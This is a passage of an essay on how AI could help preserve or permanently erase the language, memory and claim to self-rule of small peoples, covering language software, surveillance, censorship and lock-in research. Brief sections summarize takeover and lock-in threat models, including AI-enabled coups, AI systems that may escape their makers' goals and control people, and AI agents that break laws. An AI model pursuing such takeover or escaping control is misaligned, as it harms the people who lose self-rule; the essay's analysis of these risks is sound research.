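AI can also help people record and use a small language. In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, asked people to read phrases aloud for a competition. In ten days, about 2,500 people recorded more than 300 hours of speech. The broadcaster used the recordings to build software that it says transcribes Māori with about 92% accuracy. The transcripts make old interviews with native speakers much easier to search. Te Hiku declined to give the recordings to large technology companies and wrote a licence that allows their use only for the benefit of Māori.

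Tibetan exiles have an alternative to DeepZang, the Tibetan model that China is developing. In 2023 a team under the monk Lobsang Monlam in Dharamshala released software that translates Tibetan, reads printed pages, transcribes speech and reads text aloud. Exiles and scholars abroad have also scanned millions of pages of Tibetan books, which this kind of software can turn into searchable text. The University of Tartu even offers machine translation for Livonian. In November 2025 Meta released free software that transcribes speech in more than 1,600 languages, and reported that the software got fewer than one character in ten wrong for 78% of them.

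Translation may also give parents less reason to abandon a language. An Irish speaker in the 1830s needed English to follow a contract or a court case. A phone can now translate both, which raises the weaker language's status in the language-death equation. But phones also give children endless entertainment in English or Mandarin. And Ireland's experience with teaching Irish in schools shows that helping people learn a language doesn't make them speak it at home.

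### Bad text in small Wikipedias

Translation software also lets people write in languages they don't know. Jacob Judah reported in *MIT Technology Review* in 2025 that people who did not speak Greenlandic had written almost all of the roughly 1,500 articles in its Wikipedia, many with machine translation. One article gave Canada a population of 41. Kenneth Wehr, who managed the site, had asked Wikipedia to close it, and Wikipedia agreed that year. Volunteers working in four African languages told Judah that 40 to 60% of the articles in their editions were uncorrected machine translations.

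These errors can multiply because Wikipedia is often one of the largest sources of text in a small language. Models learn from the bad articles and produce more bad translations, which people post online. Mistakes built up in samizdat too, but most of its typists could read the language. Learners may also take the bad Wikipedia articles for correct usage, and fluent speakers may give up on a site that needs so much repair.

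Software can now do this damage in days, but the practice is older than today's chatbots. In 2020, readers discovered that an American teenager who didn't speak Scots had spent years writing a large part of the Scots Wikipedia.

### Models that run offline

Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without its maker's permission. Small ones fit on a memory stick and work on a laptop or a good phone without an internet connection. The maker can't see the questions or change the answers later, and the government can't delete the model from a server. People can make any number of exact copies. A smuggled model could answer a Tibetan pupil's questions about 1959 at greater length than any leaflet could.

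The police can still find the file. Xinjiang's police have already searched phones for banned files, and a model takes up far more space than a recorded Quran reading. Models small enough for a phone also make more mistakes, especially in languages with little training text.

Many of the best open-weight models come from Chinese companies, so a smuggled copy may still give Beijing's answers. Deliberate retraining can change this. In February 2025 the American company Perplexity released a DeepSeek model it had retrained to answer questions on about 300 topics that China censors. The Japanese companies whose models Ito and Takaguchi tested probably retrained them mainly to improve their Japanese, and may never have checked the models' answers about Chinese politics.

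Even a good uncensored model is useful only to people who want one. Nearly half of the students in Chen and Yang's study ignored a free tool that carried little risk, so few people may go looking for a forbidden model unless a parent or friend has already given them a reason to doubt the official answer.

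## Whether AI could end continuity for good

A ruler who could silence those parents and friends too would leave people with no reason to look for a forbidden answer. No government has managed this. Some writers on AI think a future one might, and might then stay in power for so long that nobody could recover what it had destroyed. Put together, their case runs as follows:

1. A people regains self-rule only if enough of its members still want it when an opening arrives.
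2. Carriers kept that wish alive because no ruler could fully reach them.
3. Advanced AI could let a ruler reach them.
4. Advanced AI could also let a ruler prevent the openings.
5. A people under such a ruler could therefore lose its language, memory and claim to self-rule, with no later chance to recover them.

The older cases support the first two premises, although peoples that disappeared left few records and some rulers didn't try very hard.

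If AI only helped a ruler reach the people who pass on a culture, exiles or archives might restore it after the ruler fell. If AI only prevented openings for independence, a people might want a state forever without getting one. A permanent break would require both, but the ruler wouldn't have to last forever. If children stopped learning a language today, its last native speakers would die in roughly 90 years. A regime that lasted a century and controlled every archive and exile community could therefore do permanent damage even if it later collapsed.

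### Reaching the carriers

Earlier rulers never had enough staff to watch every household. AI makes such surveillance easier, mainly by lowering its cost. *From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes a dramatic fall in the cost and labour of mass surveillance, and links such technology to self-censorship and less political diversity.

Suppose that each of Xinjiang's 11.6 million Uyghurs talks for two hours a day. Listening to it all would take 2.9 million people working eight-hour shifts. If software could transcribe and check an hour of speech for five cents, the job would cost about $420 million a year. The software would have to understand Uyghur in a noisy kitchen, and everyone would have to keep a microphone nearby. Lawfare reports that some Uyghurs already must install phone apps that alert the police to Arabic script or verses from the Quran.

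*The Limits of Authoritarian AI* (Anastasopoulos and Lian, 2026) argues that better AI can never produce perfect control. A program that looks for dissidents needs a threshold for calling someone a risk. A low threshold flags innocent people and angers them, while a high one misses real opponents. Dissidents are so rare that even an accurate program raises mostly false alarms. People also adapt by using coded language or leaving their phones at home, and local officials falsify the figures they send to their superiors.

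Their main example is China's pandemic health code, which turned red on the phones of people who had to stay at home. In 2022, officials in Henan province reportedly turned bank depositors' codes red to keep them from travelling to a protest. Such abuses contributed to the anger behind the protests that broke out across China that November.

False alarms are a less serious problem when a ruler is looking for carriers, at least at first, because carriers are common. Suppose that 80 out of 100 families teach their children a forbidden history, and that a program judges nine families in ten correctly. It will flag 74 families, 72 of them correctly. Once only one family in 100 still teaches the history, about 11 of every 12 families the program flags will be innocent. A ruler could therefore use a crude program against a widespread tradition but would struggle to find the last families that kept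 it. Those families matter because a small minority of Poles once won over millions of others within two generations.

More accurate software would reduce false alarms. If one person in 10,000 is a dissident and a program is 99.99% accurate, about half of the people it flags are dissidents.

People's adaptation to repression is harder to overcome. Marginal Revolution's *Will AI boost autocratic regimes?* (2023) quotes a study of Chinese censorship which found that AI censors became less accurate where repression had been greater, because frightened people reveal less of what they think. The drop in accuracy was larger during crises.

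But parents who hide what they think can't pass it on to their children. A dissident can stay quiet for ten years and speak when the regime weakens, but a mother who waits that long has lost most of the childhood in which she could have taught her child. Many Soviet parents avoided police attention by staying quiet, and their children grew up knowing almost nothing of what their parents thought.

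### Carrier by carrier

| Carrier | What AI would have to do | What exists now | What would still escape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | Follow ordinary conversation at home, or take up so much of a child's time that little conversation remains | Phone searches, compulsory apps, officials who stay in Uyghur homes, chatbots that children use by choice | Talk away from any microphone, and what a child infers from a parent's silence |
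| Secret school | Notice that the same children keep visiting the same adult | Face recognition, checkpoints and phone tracking in Xinjiang | A neighbour who teaches one or two children |
| Church | Monitor every sermon, and give believers approved answers in place of the clergy's | Officials inside Tibetan monasteries, automatic transcription | Private prayer, and rituals that look like a family meal |
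| Text | Delete or alter every online copy, and control what chatbots say about it | Filtered chatbots and automatic deletion in China | Paper, and files on devices that never go online |
| Underground print | Search every phone, computer and printer | Police searches of 1.2 million phones in Urumqi | Handwriting, and memory cards hidden away from phones |
| Song | Recognize banned tunes and words, and fill playlists with approved ones | Music recognition on ordinary phones | Humming, and permitted words with a second meaning |
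| Exiles | Block or fake their messages home, and identify everyone who replies | Blocked websites, pressure on relatives, software that imitates voices | Whatever exiles teach their own children abroad |

Faked messages could do more harm than they used to. Poland's security service printed forged issues of underground papers, but it could not easily imitate a relative's voice on the telephone. Software can now do this from a short recording, so families may stop trusting even the calls that get through.

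Surveillance of homes would probably end a people's language before its memory, because most of what escaped surveillance would be small, and that could be enough to pass on a memory but not a language. The claim to self-rule could survive the loss of the language, as it did in Ireland, where people kept it alive mainly in English.

### Children who agree with the ruler

A ruler would hardly need to watch families whose children sincerely supported the regime. The philosopher William MacAskill (2025) argues in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* that values have kept changing partly because rulers die and can't determine precisely what the next generation will believe. (Forethought is a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI.) He expects most future beings to be AI systems whose preferences people will choose, and thinks people may eventually be able to choose their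 children's preferences too. If a dictator could choose his subjects' preferences, they would support the regime "because they will have been designed to do so".

Developers already shape the preferences of AI systems, though imperfectly. Nobody can shape a child's preferences in the same way, and the persuasion experiments mostly measured short-lived changes in single opinions. It is easier to imagine a milder version, in which the state gives every child a friendly AI tutor from kindergarten onwards that never mentions the country was once independent. Masuria's Polish speakers became loyal Germans under a state with much weaker tools.

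Even this might not work everywhere. In *Resisting Education*, Carvalho and colleagues find that resistance can make it impossible for a government to eliminate a cultural trait through schooling. But people in their model resist by learning less at school, teaching more at home, or campaigning for different schools. If a government could prevent all three, the result would no longer apply.

### Closing the openings

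*AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, Forethought, 2023) lists four things that have brought down governments: foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, technological or social change, and rebellion. It argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, could remove all four. Society might then reach lock-in, a point after which some of its important features are very unlikely to change. The paper claims only that this is feasible and says little about how likely it is.

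At least three of these causes helped peoples in the older cases. Foreign armies defeated Poland's rulers, and the Irish rebelled. The deaths of three elderly Soviet leaders between November 1982 and March 1985 brought Gorbachev to power, which helped the Baltic states.

Foreign intervention would stop being a threat only if one government, or something close to it, ruled the world. Even without war, free countries can weaken a regime by example. Finnveden and his co-authors cite the economist Bryan Caplan's argument that Soviet Party members lost faith in their system because people elsewhere were plainly richer and happier.

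AI systems don't age, so a regime that relied on them could avoid the problem of succession. This may matter less than it seems, because one analysis found that the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer if nobody aged.

New technology can spread ideas that a ruler dislikes, as printing spread Protestantism. Finnveden and colleagues expect this to stop mattering if one coalition gets so far ahead that no invention could help a weak group overtake it.

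Rebellions often succeed because soldiers or police refuse to stop them. During the Moscow coup of August 1991, troops refused to storm the Russian parliament. The coup collapsed within three days, and Estonia and Latvia completed their independence. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) warns that leaders could replace soldiers and police with AI systems loyal only to the leaders themselves.

Lian (2026), in *Authoritarian AI's Last-Mile Problem*, objects that surveillance does not guarantee enforcement, because a regime's enforcers can shirk, defect or disobey. This is a good objection as long as the enforcers are human. In Iran, street cameras did not stop women from defying the dress code, or millions of people from protesting in January 2026. According to Anastasopoulos and Lian, the regime survived by using live ammunition and foreign militias, and may have killed more than 30,000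 people. Foreigners with no ties to the protesters partly replaced soldiers who might have hesitated, and robots could replace such soldiers more completely.

The ruler would also have to keep the AI systems loyal. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make advanced AI reliably pursue the goals its makers intend. If this problem is solved, they think a regime could keep its systems' goals from drifting by storing exact copies, reloading an original version to check later ones, and taking a majority vote among many copies. If it isn't solved but people keep building more powerful AI, the AI itself may end up controlling the conquered people, who would still lack self-rule.

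A regime could start without any of this. MacAskill describes how a government that is secure for ten years could use that time to make itself secure for another 20, and then another 40, which he calls "lock-in escape velocity". Together those periods last 70 years, long enough for most adults who remembered independence to die.

Such a regime might not care what language its subjects spoke. Finnveden and colleagues suggest that it might need only enough surveillance to stop others from building weapons of mass destruction, forming a rival power or leaving to settle in space. Under such a regime, Estonians could go on holding song festivals for centuries with no chance of restoring their state.

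### Losses that nobody intends

A culture can also fade without anyone trying to end it. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that customs, beliefs and stories have always needed people to pass them on. This gave people some protection, because a culture that badly harmed the people who carried it tended to disappear with them. If AI systems produce most stories, choose who sees them and provide much of people's companionship, culture could change without that check. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) describes AI as an active participant in culture that affects what people emphasize and neglect.

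A small people might begin to lose its language without anyone deciding to end it. A child in Tallinn, for example, might have parents who are tired after work and an AI companion that works best in English and can talk for as long as the child likes. That child may speak less Estonian each year.

*Memetic Capture* (Sahoo, 2026) argues that people might never notice such a loss. They know when they can't find work, but culture shapes what they want, so they may not miss what they have lost. *Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) objects that scenarios of gradual decline include only feedback that makes things worse, and leave out people who notice the decline, organize against it and react badly to pressure.

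Irish history gives each of them some support. Parents gave up Irish with little protest. The Gaelic League later organized against the loss, but too late to bring the language back to most homes.

Unintended loss should be easier to reverse than deliberate erasure, because nobody is destroying archives or threatening exiles. But it also gives people no enemy to resist. A ruler could exploit this by providing excellent AI services in the official language and poor ones in the minority language, then leaving parents to decide which language to raise their children in.

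### Subjects whose labour nobody needs

Governments have always needed people to work, pay taxes and fight. Kulveit and colleagues argue that this dependence may have done more than elections to make states serve their citizens. It also gave conquered peoples leverage. Irish tenants could withhold rent, and Polish shipyard workers could stop building ships. If machines built the ships, a strike would put almost no pressure on the ruler.

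A ruler in this position might not bother to assimilate anyone. Carvalho (2025), in *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, thinks elites who no longer need skilled workers may stop paying for public education, which has been one of the main tools of assimilation. A neglected people might keep its language better than one that attends good schools. But its members would have little to bargain with, so their identity would do little to help them regain self-rule.

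*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) predicts that AI will instead make authoritarian states less secure in the long run. AI could leave many citizens redundant and resentful, and AI agents, which police can't frighten, might break the law or undermine the regime. The resentful citizens would be dangerous mainly if the regime still depended on human police or lost control of its machines.

Carvalho calls his worst case a tail risk, an unlikely but catastrophic outcome. He thinks the closest precedent is what colonialism did to indigenous societies. Colonial governments took land and children, and attacked religious rituals, hunting, fishing and political institutions. Many communities lost their role models and could neither keep up their old way of life nor find a place in the new one.

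He uses the comparison to explain how people might lose their skills, but it also fits the loss of nationality quite well, because settlers in North America mostly wanted the land and had little use for the labour of the people living on it.

Kulveit and colleagues use the Indigenous peoples of North America to illustrate a much milder outcome. Modern tools have helped these peoples make more elaborate traditional art and keep their communities in closer touch, yet their cultures remain marginal in the states around them. The two comparisons are compatible, because one describes the destruction and the other describes what people have rebuilt since then.

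Canada sent about 150,000 Indigenous children to residential schools over more than a century. In its 2021 census, about 1.8 million people identified as Indigenous, but only about 13% of them could hold a conversation in an Indigenous language. Even such a long campaign against families damaged language far more than identity.

### Three degrees of loss

A language, memory or claim to self-rule can be lost to different degrees:

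- **Suppression:** living people still carry it but can't express it openly, like Estonians who privately disbelieved the Soviet account of 1940.
- **A reversible break:** the community has stopped passing it on, but people can restore it from exiles, books or recordings, as Portuguese converts did when they reached Amsterdam and learned Judaism from rabbis.
- **Irreversible loss:** too little survives to restore it, or nobody who might want to restore it will ever be able to.

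Irreversible cultural loss predates AI. MacAskill gives the example of the Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France. In 1209 Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them that killed about 200,000 people, and by 1350 the sect had disappeared across Europe. Historians know its beliefs largely from the records of the inquisitors who hunted its members. A modern nation would be much harder to erase, because it has exiles in many countries and copies of its books in foreign libraries.

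Digital copying strengthens this protection. The methods that Finnveden and colleagues expect a ruler to use to preserve a regime's values would work just as well for a conquered people's culture. They note that writing records only part of what its authors thought, so nobody can ask the Bible's writers about a new dilemma. Old Prussian has only a few short texts, whereas a hidden archive could now hold thousands of hours of speech and an AI tutor that answers a learner's questions. Current models are weak in many small languages, however.

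The ruler would have to find every copy, because one would be enough for the people if they also had a working device and someone who wanted to use it. A memory card left in a drawer may become unreadable within a few decades.

Even with a perfect archive, a people's language would be easier to restore than its claim to self-rule. Someone can learn Estonian from recordings without feeling Estonian. Hebrew became an everyday language again partly because millions of people already thought of themselves as Jews.

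One free country could keep both the archive and some of the people safe, so a ruler who wanted to make the loss permanent would need near-global control. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that one country or alliance will dominate the world in the decades after AGI, because a small lead in AI could quickly become a decisive one. The blog post *By strong default ASI will end liberal democracy* makes a similar argument about superintelligence (AI far more capable than any human). One reader replied that the argument assumes one side can gain uncontested control before anyone else responds.

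If several powers survived, exiles could still find refuge, but they might never have a chance to return. MacAskill also considers a future in which defence is so much easier than attack that each power keeps its territory indefinitely. Exiles could then keep teaching their children in safety, but no foreign army would ever defeat the government at home. After a few generations abroad, their descendants might no longer speak the language, like most Polish Americans, even if they had every book and recording.
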